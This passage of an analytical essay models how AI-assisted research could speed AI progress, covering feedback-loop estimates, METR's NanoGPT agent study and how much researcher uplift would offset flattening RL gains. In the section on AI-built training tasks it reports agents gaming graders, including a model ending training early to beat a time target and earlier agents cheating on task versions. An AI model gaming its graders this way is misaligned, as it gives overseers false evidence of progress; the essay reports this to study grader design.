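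More AI labour can change this result considerably. If AI labour is six times human labour but AI can do only half the tasks, human labour is the main limit, and each newly automated task frees people to work on the tasks that are slowing progress. With Tadepalli's central figures, the loop gain is then about 2, and progress would already be accelerating. By August 2026, Anthropic's agents had reached this six-to-one ratio measured in hours, though an agent's hour is probably worth much less than a person's. Applying this model to a real laboratory therefore requires knowing how much useful work its agents do.

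### The case of full automation

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts from the point where AI can do all AI research, which makes the condition for acceleration much simpler. The supply of AI labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, so one percent more efficiency means one percent more labour. If labour is the only input to research, the loop gain equals the return to research.

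Eth and Davidson compared the pace of software improvement in several fields with growth in the number of researchers, and estimated returns of 1 to 4. Almost all of that range implies acceleration. Tadepalli presents it alongside earlier and later estimates by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
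| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

None of these estimates applies directly to partial automation. If AI supplies half the labour and people the other half, a 1% increase in AI labour raises total labour by only 0.5%, so a return of 1.89 gives a loop gain of 0.95. The need for experiment compute weakens the loop further. If compute is fixed and labour's exponent is 0.55, research accelerates only if the return is above 1.8, even with full automation. If AI supplies half the labour, the return must be above 3.6, which is near the top of Eth and Davidson's range.

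These calculations could still underestimate the effect of full automation. They treat progress as a growing number of equally able researchers, but models also become more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since an AI could work on its own intelligence whenever that was more useful than working on efficiency. The possible underestimate matters less while people still make most of the difficult choices.

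### A sceptical case and the replies

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to argue that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. That means a loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2, well below the paper's 0.56. That range is still a reasonable estimate for mid-2026, because an uplift of 1.5 to 3 gives nearly the same result at a return of 1. Feedback this weak would eventually make progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast.

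*Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's main arguments. Naam cites OpenAI data showing that AI can still automate only short pieces of research. Naam also argues that each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Finally, Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

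Naam made the last point in September 2026, and it is now out of date because METR has since published its finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, two economists who also doubt that an intelligence explosion is near, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has cost more than the one before. Rising costs don't settle whether a speedup compounds or fades, because ideas get harder to find in all of these models, including those in which progress accelerates. The answer depends on whether better AI supplies the extra research effort or companies have to keep buying it.

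Naam's argument about resources is strong for now, because companies still have to pay for continued growth. Below the threshold, lasting growth comes from adding people and chips, and feedback only increases how much each addition contributes.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes the argument about short tasks. As Smith reports, Patel points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel expects similar progress in AI research, because it too has results that a computer can check and rewards persistence and ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. That is a good reason not to assume that the loop gain will stay at its 2026 level. But the radical speedup Patel predicts begins only when AI matches the best human researchers, and many research decisions can't be checked quickly.

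Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with sceptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at real jobs. If AI-assisted research solved that problem, each further ECI point could add much more to research effort than the last 16 did. If it mainly raised models' scores on tasks they already do well, the ECI could keep rising while each point added less.

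## Could AI-assisted research extend reinforcement learning, or only improve narrow skills?

AI helps much more with some parts of AI research than with others, but estimates of the loop gain treat the research as a single activity. AI helps most where results can be checked quickly and cheaply. An agent can time a piece of code in seconds, so it can try hundreds of versions and keep the fastest. A new architecture, the basic design of a model, is harder to judge because a laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars on a training run to learn whether it works at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up work on running and prompting models more than work on architectures.

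Experience so far fits this. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google system, made an important program for training Gemini 23 percent faster. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent adjust the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which cut training time by about 11 percent. The successful changes included new values for existing settings and even a different random seed. Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking.

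Ryan Greenblatt gives a similar assessment on the Dwarkesh Podcast (August 2026). Greenblatt thinks that models can now match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that mediocre researchers aren't much help to a laboratory.

### Growth spurts

Fast progress on the easy parts may not last. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, training a model requires two processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows from:

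1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves only A₂. Suppose both efficiencies start at 2, so that each process uses half the compute and A is 1.

| A₂ | Overall efficiency (A) | Gain from the latest doubling of A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 1.88 | 6% |
| Unlimited | 2 | |

This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of working time. The first doubling of A₂ increases training efficiency by a third, but the fourth increases it by only 6 percent.

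The feedback also weakens. Suppose the loop gain would be 3 if the second process used all the compute. While it uses half, the gain is 1.5, and progress on that process accelerates by itself. After two doublings, the process uses only a fifth of the compute, so the gain falls to 0.6 and the acceleration fades, unless AI has started to improve the first process too.

A spurt can also end because a component is close to its limit. For example, if kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, already use half of what the chip can deliver, they can become at most twice as fast. In the example above, that would raise overall efficiency by only a third. Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup of training code was possible only because the code started at less than 2 percent of the best achievable speed. Code that a laboratory has tuned for years is unlikely to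 have so much room for improvement.

Short bursts of progress make flattening harder to forecast. Rapid improvements in kernel speed and inference cost could make up for weaker gains from RL for a while, and anyone who extended that trend would overestimate later progress.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value more generally. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow kind, so AI could keep getting better at AI research while its usefulness elsewhere grew no faster than before.

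Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples in one year and rises ninefold, or two triplings, in the next. If each tripling in the second year adds only half as much broad capability as the tripling in the first, broad capabilities advance no faster in the second year. This could happen if tasks outside research depend on data that better algorithms can't replace.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and might eventually spread to work that is harder to check. But benchmarks disproportionately test the easily checked subjects, so a capability index could keep rising while gains in broader work flattened.

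In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel asked three researchers what technical obstacle could keep superintelligence from arriving by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said models might excel at every benchmark and training task people create but never quite manage the real version. Millidge considers this unlikely because skills from RL already carry over to other tasks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, suggested that whatever models do worst, such as judgement or checking their own work, might keep limiting research for more model generations than people expect. A person does not become 100 times as productive, for example, by using a model that writes far more code than they do.

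### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. A robot picks the low apples more cheaply than a person but can't reach the high ones. In their model, λ is the share of possible improvements within an agent's reach. x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. The share still on the tree is:

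remaining = λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

Suppose agents can find 40 percent of the improvements, and find those at five times the rate per dollar that people do (r_A is 0.5 per $1,000 and r_H is 0.1).

| Spending | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 16% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 25% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 37% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |

For the same money, agents find more improvements in total than people until spending reaches about $4,400. But a laboratory with a larger budget would find more improvements by switching to people after about $2,000, because beyond that point each additional dollar is better spent on people. Running the agents a second time would add little, since they would already have found most of the easy improvements. A second agent is therefore worth less than a second person, even if the first agent is worth as much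 as one person.

In this model, a new AI system produces a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the pace that people set. The next system can find harder improvements, which produces another jump. When companies release systems every few months, the jumps can look like steady progress. Agents could sustain this progress without people only if enough improvements lie just beyond their current abilities. Each further one percent improvement they find has to make the next system good enough to find more than another one percent.

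Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate, based on evidence from early 2026, that agents could advance a well-studied optimisation problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before getting stuck. The model covers only agents that work alone, so it leaves out people who use AI to make the harder improvements faster. Much of the uplift at the laboratories probably comes from these people.

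### Agents and people on the same budget

In July 2026, METR (2026) turned this idea into a measurement. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. In the apple example, it is $4,400. METR tested the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than 2.

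To estimate the human labor involved, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. Those records took 142 hours and produced a combined improvement of 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per percent. An AI judge's estimate for all the records, corrected for its tendency to underestimate, was about 16 hours per percent. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500 per percent. The cost per percent stayed surprisingly stable while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

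METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each and five days to improve on a record from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 found no improvements, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The table shows the results for the two best models.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed improvement | about 1.5% | about 1% |
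| Share of the improvement that the contest's maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 per percent | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people need $2,500 per percent | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per percent | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Each model achieved about as much as one or two human contributions. The dollar figures are much less certain because they depend heavily on the cost of human work, which METR probably underestimated. METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or 28 hours for each of 18 records. Including this time would roughly double the human cost.

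The agents also spent their money badly. Experiments took 70 to 90 percent of it in most runs. A better setup could probably cut that cost, but METR doubts that the savings would let the agents find much more. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them new combinations of a few settings. The maintainer would accept many of these changes but expects them to be less useful for other models. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, the kind of improvement that people often contribute.

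In an earlier study from April, METR (2026) sorted 77 records from the same contest by originality. Four credited both an AI agent and a person, and all four were rated shallow or moderate. Human contributors had found deeper ideas, including Muon, a training method later used on much larger models. However, many recent human records were no deeper than those four, so this is weak evidence of a difference between agents and people. One agent also found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months, a problem people had missed.

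The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that newer models could change this result, and the best ones of late 2026 are clearly stronger than Opus 4.8. Still, agents soon ran out of ideas on a problem where each attempt takes less than two minutes to check, so they should do worse where checking takes longer. On the other hand, experts had already worked on NanoGPT for two years, while large-scale RL for reasoning is newer and may have more easy improvements left.

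### AI-built training tasks

AI assistance could delay flattening by supplying useful training tasks, which RL may run short of. Each task needs a problem, a simulated environment where the model can act, and a grader that turns the result into a reward. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* calls building these environments "the new data labeling", after the earlier work of marking up examples by hand. Developers must decide which parts of a real system to simulate fully and which to fake. Agents could write most of the code, let a model attempt each task, and keep the tasks the model solves only some of the time.

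Greenblatt expects companies to do this for AI research. For example, a model might get eight chips and have to train a small language model as well as it can, with a reward that depends on the result. Other tasks could involve image generators or implementing a given research idea. Greenblatt thinks companies are already training on some such tasks, and expects the skills to transfer fairly well, though not amazingly, to research on large models.

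Public evidence is mostly indirect. One reader of a Redwood Research post asked why the post gave so little weight to AI-built training tasks, a route to self-improvement the reader found plausible. Building a training task takes much the same skill as designing a test for AI systems, and METR found that by autumn 2026 models had only just become good enough at designing such tests. AI could therefore already do much of the programming, while people still decide which tasks are worth having.

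Bad graders are the main danger. In the NanoGPT experiment, Opus 4.8 improved its time by ending training as soon as the model first reached the target, which the maintainer rejected as brittle. METR had already rewritten the task several times because agents cheated on earlier versions. A grader that measured only time would have rewarded the trick, and a model trained on thousands of tasks graded this way would learn to look for tricks. Adding tasks faster than people can check them could make the models worse.

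Even with good graders, such tasks might teach only narrow skills. Patel's example is the discovery of scaling laws, which took careful thought about what to measure and had no quick reward. Greenblatt replies that the main ideas in machine learning are simple compared with those in mathematics. Greenblatt thinks models lack a feel for which experiments will work, and that practice on many small experiments could provide it. That is plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of how well such practice transfers to frontier research.

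### More efficient RL

Better RL methods would get more capability out of the same compute. Khatri and colleagues showed that methods differ greatly in how fast they improve a model and in the level at which its performance plateaus, so AI-assisted research could find better ones.

*我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's summary and partial transcript of Patel's discussion, reports Millidge's explanation of why RL has worked better than expected. Before RL, developers train the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning, which Millidge estimates takes it 80 percent of the way to the finished model. RL then refines its behaviour. A model that learns by copying examples has to match every word, including the unimportant ones. In RL, the only feedback is whether the answer was right, so the useful signal isn't lost in noise. AI can help with both stages by producing better reasoning examples and tuning the RL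 that follows.

The history of RL gives some reason to think AI-assisted research could extend it. Greenblatt thinks that RL could have produced interesting mathematical reasoning even in GPT-3 if someone had scaled it up and got the many small details right. Researchers would have got there sooner if they could have run each experiment as soon as they thought of it, without bugs, and agents are already good at that kind of work.

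But AI may be less able to find a successor to RL. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten and the third researcher in the discussion, argues that progress has looked smooth only because a new idea arrived each time an old one ran into diminishing returns, as RL did when pretraining slowed. If the next step needs another such idea, models trained on today's tasks may be unable to find it, since someone first has to decide what to optimise. Schulman recalls an early intuition at OpenAI that predicting text could not lead to intelligence, because the parts of a text that require understanding contribute so little to the measured error. An agent rewarded for progress on the goals of that time would have had little reason to try text prediction.

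The three disagree about how soon AI will overcome this. Schulman and Millidge expect researchers to become ten times as productive within about two years. O'Neill expects that to take five to ten years, because researchers still have to absorb the results and choose the next experiment. Schulman also thinks that within three to four years AI could surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer. On present evidence, AI assistance is more likely to improve existing RL methods than to replace them. That could postpone flattening, perhaps by several model generations, but each method would still have a limit.

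### Learning from deployment

Models could also learn from the work they do for users. This would give developers a supply of real tasks and might narrow the gap between training and actual jobs. According to O'Neill, Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model on internal benchmarks every five hours and releases it only if it has improved. Partial automation helps because agents can sort records of past work, turn them into training tasks and run the tests.

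O'Neill reports that when developers make hundreds of small updates for one customer or one kind of task, models that learn by imitating good answers start to lose general abilities. RL changes a model less, so it preserves more of what the model already knows, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Millidge adds that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why companies keep returning to pretraining.

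Much of the work also lacks a reliable grader. A user may accept a report without noticing an error, and the result of a business decision may take months to appear. Cursor's method is evidence for frequent updates in programming, a favourable field because tests give quick results. It doesn't show that a model can learn a new job by doing it, an ability that Patel considers missing from today's systems. The three researchers expect the interval between new models to shrink from months to weeks, days and eventually hours. Those models could still depend on larger pretraining runs for much of their improvement.

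### Thinking longer than in training

A model might also keep improving when it uses more inference compute on a task than it used in training. Tillman (2026) calls this "compute extrapolation" in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. If a model learned to reason with at most 100,000 tokens and does even better with a million, the developer gets the extra performance without running million-token attempts throughout training.

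Tillman measures it from a point N, chosen so that tasks using no more than N operations account for 99 percent of training compute. This keeps a few unusually long attempts from distorting the measure. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with those that the earlier curve f predicts:

performance at F operations = f(N) + p × [f(F) − f(N)]

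Suppose each tenfold increase in inference raised a score by 10 points within the training range. With a slope of 0.5 and a ceiling of 100 times N, the model can gain 5 points from each of two further tenfold increases beyond that range, for a total of 10.

*e3*, a 2025 paper, found that most early reasoning models couldn't do this and stopped improving once they exceeded their training budget. They did better after being trained to explore by trying several hypotheses and checking and revising their work before settling on an answer. Tillman thinks the leading laboratories have begun to master compute extrapolation only since late 2025, and perhaps only in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. AI-assisted research could extend this ability by finding better ways to manage long records of work or to coordinate many agents.

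METR's NanoGPT runs fit this account. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped early, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements after thousands of dollars of spending. But companies don't publish how much compute their models use per task in training, so outsiders can't tell how far these runs exceeded that amount.

More inference also has diminishing returns. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that in every period it examined, performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens. That number has risen over time, but the gain per token has shown no consistent trend. Cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes about 25 (10^1.4) times as much inference. A laboratory might accept that for a hard research problem whose solution improves every later model, but it would be much harder to justify for everyday use.

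## How large a speedup would make up for the lost gains?

Better methods and longer thinking may keep gains from flattening for a while, but probably not forever. Once they do flatten, a laboratory can regain its old pace only by speeding up its other research, with people still doing part of the work. The example below estimates how much faster its researchers would have to be, using illustrative numbers that don't describe any particular company.

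### A worked example

Suppose that training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, which is a growth rate of 2.485 in natural log units. While reasoning RL is producing fast gains, it doubles this rate to 4.970, or 144-fold a year. When those gains flatten, growth falls back to 12-fold a year.

In this example, RL had been providing a 12-fold gain every year. That is slightly more than the gain from GPT-4o to o1, which Epoch AI estimated was equivalent to roughly ten times more pretraining compute. Whatever replaces RL has to provide a gain that large each year.

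AI assistance speeds up only the software part, so training compute still contributes ln 4, or 1.386. Software has to supply the rest:

software speedup needed = (4.970 − 1.386) / 1.099 = 3.26

If labour and experiment compute have equal weights, the software speedup is the square root of researcher uplift. The laboratory therefore needs an uplift of 3.26², or about 11. A smaller uplift U makes up only part of the loss:

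share of the loss made up = 0.44 × (√U − 1)

Here 0.44 is software's share of ordinary progress. In the table, a pace of 1 is the ordinary pace and 2 is the pace before flattening.

| Researcher uplift | Software speedup | Overall pace | Share of the loss made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.18 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.32 | 32% |
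| 4 | 2 | 1.44 | 44% |
| 10.6 | 3.26 | 2 | 100% |

Uplifts of 1.5 to 3, which seemed likely for mid-2026, would make up between a tenth and a third of the loss. An uplift of 10, which Cotra inferred for Anthropic in autumn 2026, would make up nearly all of it.

Replacing the whole loss also depends much more on the compute bottleneck than small gains do.

| Assumption about labour and experiment compute | Uplift needed to make up the whole loss |
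|---|---|
| σ = 1, labour's exponent 0.7 | 5.4 |
| σ = 1, labour's exponent 0.55 | 8.6 |
| σ = 1, labour's exponent 0.5 | 10.6 |
| σ = 1, labour's exponent one-third | 35 |
| σ = 0.7, equal weights | 40 |
| σ = 0.5, equal weights | No uplift is enough |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort, so AI assistance can make up at most 44 percent of the loss. The disagreement about σ therefore becomes important when AI assistance has to replace gains as large as those from RL, although it matters little at an uplift of 2.

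An uplift of 3.26 would be enough if the laboratory could also raise its experiment compute to 3.26 times its normal trend. But it would need the extra chips just when its models had started to improve more slowly.

### Did reasoning RL double the pace?

The example assumes a doubling, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best check on that assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, then uses an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score from the difference between the two. On a given benchmark, each additional point of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. This makes it reasonable to compare points per year across periods, even though the benchmarks have changed.

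Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. The best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. The ratio of the two rates, calculated before rounding, is about 2.2. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for a single change in the frontier's rate of improvement and estimated the ratio at 1.85, with a 90 percent interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

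A doubling is therefore a fair round estimate of the acceleration, and it makes a large difference to the work models can do. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, the length of the tasks models can complete grows roughly ninefold a year at 14 points a year, but only about threefold at half that pace.

RL may not have caused all of the acceleration. Epoch AI points out that developers started using more inference compute, more RL and visible chains of reasoning within the same few months. One of the four measures it examined, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. On work of that kind, progress may slow little when gains from RL flatten, so a small speedup could be enough to make up for the loss.

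Part of the improvement was also a jump rather than a faster trend. The first reasoning models were nearly 5 points above the trend for other models, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. That jump would remain after gains flatten, so AI assistance doesn't have to replace it.

The required uplift is very sensitive to how much RL contributed. If RL multiplied the ordinary pace by m, the software speedup needed is:

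1 + (m − 1) / 0.44

| RL multiplied the pace by | Software speedup needed | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.85 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 2.2 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 3.1 | 5.7 | 33 |

At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, uplifts that laboratories may already have reached would be enough to make up for the lost gains, but at the high end the laboratory would need an uplift well beyond any its staff have reported.

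### Counting RL only once

Reasoning RL is itself a software advance, so anyone repeating this calculation with other figures has to avoid counting it twice. The estimate of threefold yearly growth in efficiency comes from research on pretraining and excludes RL. Ho and colleagues' method produces a higher estimate of the rate of software progress than earlier work did, and the tenfold estimate also covers the later stages of training.

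Suppose the tenfold figure measures ordinary progress and RL had doubled the total. Software then supplies 62 percent of progress, and the speedup needed falls to 2.6, for an uplift of 6.8. The task may look easier only because the tenfold figure already includes the RL gains that are about to disappear.

A consistent version would split the tenfold growth into 3-fold ordinary progress and 3.3-fold progress from RL. In that case, RL raised the overall pace by only 48 percent. When the gains from RL flatten, software progress has to become 2.1 times as fast to make up for the loss, which takes an uplift of 4.4. This is the most hopeful version of the example because RL had contributed less.

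If AI assistance already gave a laboratory's researchers an uplift of 2 before flattening, that help was part of the old pace. RL contributed less to that pace than the table assumes, so the drop is smaller. But the laboratory still needs a total uplift of about 11 to return to the old pace, and the 2 it already had isn't a new gain.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each unit of log effective compute adds about 6.5 ECI points. At that rate, the example's 12-fold annual growth should add 16 points a year, but models without reasoning gained only 6. One possible reason is that the estimate compares models of different ages, so some of the 6.5 points may come from better methods rather than more compute. The example doesn't use this conversion, but estimates of how strongly extra compute feeds back into progress do.

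### Holding the faster pace

An uplift of 11 restores the old pace only at first. The speedup from a constant AI contribution fades, so AI has to contribute more each year to maintain that pace.

Suppose that the return to research is 1 and that people and chips together triple research effort every year. Efficiency then triples every year too. To keep software progress at twice that rate, efficiency and research effort must both grow ninefold a year. People and chips supply a factor of 3, so AI's contribution, the factor by which it multiplies everyone else's effort, must also triple each year, from 2 at the start to 6 after one year and 18 after two.

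A higher return to research doesn't make this easier. With a return of 2, tripling research effort each year would raise efficiency ninefold a year, and doubling that pace would mean 81-fold growth a year. Effort would still have to grow ninefold a year, so AI's contribution would still have to triple.

The required increase is even larger when measured as researcher uplift. If experiment compute stays on its old trend and labour's exponent is 0.5, tripling AI's contribution requires nine times the uplift. An uplift of 4 would have to rise to 36 after one year and 324 after two. In the main example, doubling software progress makes up only 44 percent of the loss.

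The table works backwards, from how quickly AI's contribution grows to the speedup that lasts.

| Yearly growth in AI's contribution | Lasting software speedup | Share of the loss made up | Yearly growth in uplift this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0% | None |
| 1.5-fold | 1.37 | 16% | 2.25-fold |
| 2-fold | 1.63 | 28% | 4-fold |
| 3-fold | 2 | 44% | 9-fold |
| 12-fold | 3.26 | 100% | 144-fold |

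Recent growth mostly falls near the top of this table. If AI gave researchers no net help in early 2025 and an uplift of 1.5 to 3 by mid-2026, its contribution to research effort grew roughly 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year. If uplift really rose to 10 by the autumn, the contribution more than doubled in a few months, a rate of more than threefold a year. Nobody knows whether growth that fast can continue. No laboratory where people still do a fixed part of the work can reach the last row, where uplift grows 144-fold a year.

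The lasting gain from partial automation is probably smaller than the gain in the first table. A laboratory might recover a third of the lost pace when gains from RL flatten, then slow down again unless its AI keeps taking over new kinds of work.

### If compute slows as well

These figures assume that training compute keeps growing fourfold a year. If it only doubled each year, the ordinary pace would fall by 28 percent, even leaving RL aside. Software progress would then have to be 3.9 times as fast to restore the pace from before the flattening, and that would require an uplift of 15.

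| Researcher uplift | Overall pace, compute growing 4-fold | Overall pace, compute growing 2-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| 10.6 | 2 | 1.72 |
| 15 | 2.28 | 2 |

An uplift of 2 would no longer replace any of the loss from RL, because making up for the slower growth in compute alone would take an uplift of 2.7.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave ordinary software progress at threefold a year. Suppose that experiment compute also slows from tripling to doubling each year, while labour still triples. If compute and labour have equal weight, research effort grows 2.4-fold a year (√(2 × 3)), and efficiency eventually grows no faster than that. The required software speedup then rises to 4.8, and the required uplift to 23.

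AI assistance may also be worth less in such a world because agents would have fewer easy improvements to find. Today's agents work at laboratories whose experiment budgets grow every year, and larger budgets allow experiments that nobody could afford before. Some of these lead to new, fairly easy improvements, which agents are good at finding. If budgets stopped growing, people and agents would use up the easy improvements, and the remaining problems would need slow, original work. On this view, part of the speedup that seems to come from AI labour today comes from the extra chips that larger budgets buy.

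The argument is plausible but easy to overstate, because researchers short of chips would work more on methods that produce gains at small scale.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, models a strict version of this dependence. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency. In the paper's main model, software progress depends only on experiment compute. If experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of software efficiency eventually becomes proportional to that of experiment compute. Halving the growth rate of all compute, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

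The result hardly changes when the researchers add human labour to their model. If staff grows 1.6-fold a year regardless of compute, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The researchers don't include AI labour, and they assume no self-sustaining acceleration.

They tested one part of their model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same training methods but differ in compute. If the theory is right, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after a correction for models trained with an inefficient mix of size and data. They estimate that ten times more training compute makes the time horizon almost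 three times as long. The support for the theory is modest because the test covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own 2025 spending projections, under which compute stays roughly on its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays would be longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

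Delays grow this long because forecasts of distant milestones depend mostly on the growth rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives an example that starts from o1, which has a time horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a one-month horizon takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the old rate of one doubling every 218 days. At half that growth rate, it takes 9.6 years. METR expected a milder slowdown than Whitfill, Snodin and Becker did, because companies short of compute would invest more in better algorithms.

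The forecast may be too optimistic for the flattening scenario, because it treats growth from 2019 to 2025 as steady and links all of it to compute. Epoch AI found that time horizons began to grow about 40 percent faster in October 2024. If RL caused that acceleration and its gains then flattened, additional compute would lengthen time horizons less than the model predicts. The forecast may also be too pessimistic, because it leaves out AI labour, and any real uplift from that labour would shorten the delays. The timing is more reassuring, because if the flattening came in 2027, compute would still be growing quickly on OpenAI's projections.

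### Revenue that pays for compute

Revenue from better models pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several ways this revenue can improve the next model. It can be spent on training compute or data, which improve the model directly, or on experiments and running AI researchers, which improve it through better algorithms. Direct spending could in principle keep progress accelerating even if algorithms never improved.

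A rough calculation shows how strong the route through training compute is. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the best models gained 14 ECI points a year. If better models caused all of that growth, each point raises revenue by about 8 percent. At 6.5 points per unit of log compute, 10 percent more compute adds 0.6 points and raises revenue by about 5 percent, so the loop returns about half of the original increase.

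That is close to an upper limit, because some revenue comes from new customers for models that already exist. If the true conversion is 2.6 points, which would fit the slower trend before reasoning models, the loop returns only about a fifth.

Current spending gives no sign that compute growth is about to slow. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Because most of the money comes from investors, compute can keep growing for years before revenue catches up with spending. But if a visible slowdown changed investors' expectations, budgets could fall faster than revenue.

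Local opposition is a limit as well as money, and has led to the cancellation of $85 billion of American data centre projects in three years. Rules that delay the release of new models could also slow revenue, and therefore the next round of spending. In the longer run, the economy may not grow fast enough to support ever larger research budgets.

The revenue loop could help a laboratory when gains from RL flatten if its existing models kept attracting customers. But the loop amplifies the loss from RL and the gain from AI assistance equally, so it doesn't change the share of the loss that AI assistance makes up. If AI assistance makes up only part of the loss, capability still grows more slowly than before, and the loop adds to the slowdown.

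With an uplift of 4, for example, 56 percent of the lost pace would still be missing. If the loop feeds back a fifth of any change and spending follows revenue, growth in training compute would eventually fall from fourfold to about 2.8-fold a year. If the loop fed back half, growth in compute would stop, which is hard to believe while new customers keep arriving. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, and a laboratory benefits from the loop only if its researchers speed up enough to outweigh the lost gains from RL.

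### A comparison with full automation

*Speed-up calculator*, an online tool by Davidson published by Forethought, estimates a related quantity: how much faster progress would be if AI did all AI research but progress did not accelerate by itself. Davidson's quick best guess is that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress would be 2.1 times as fast.

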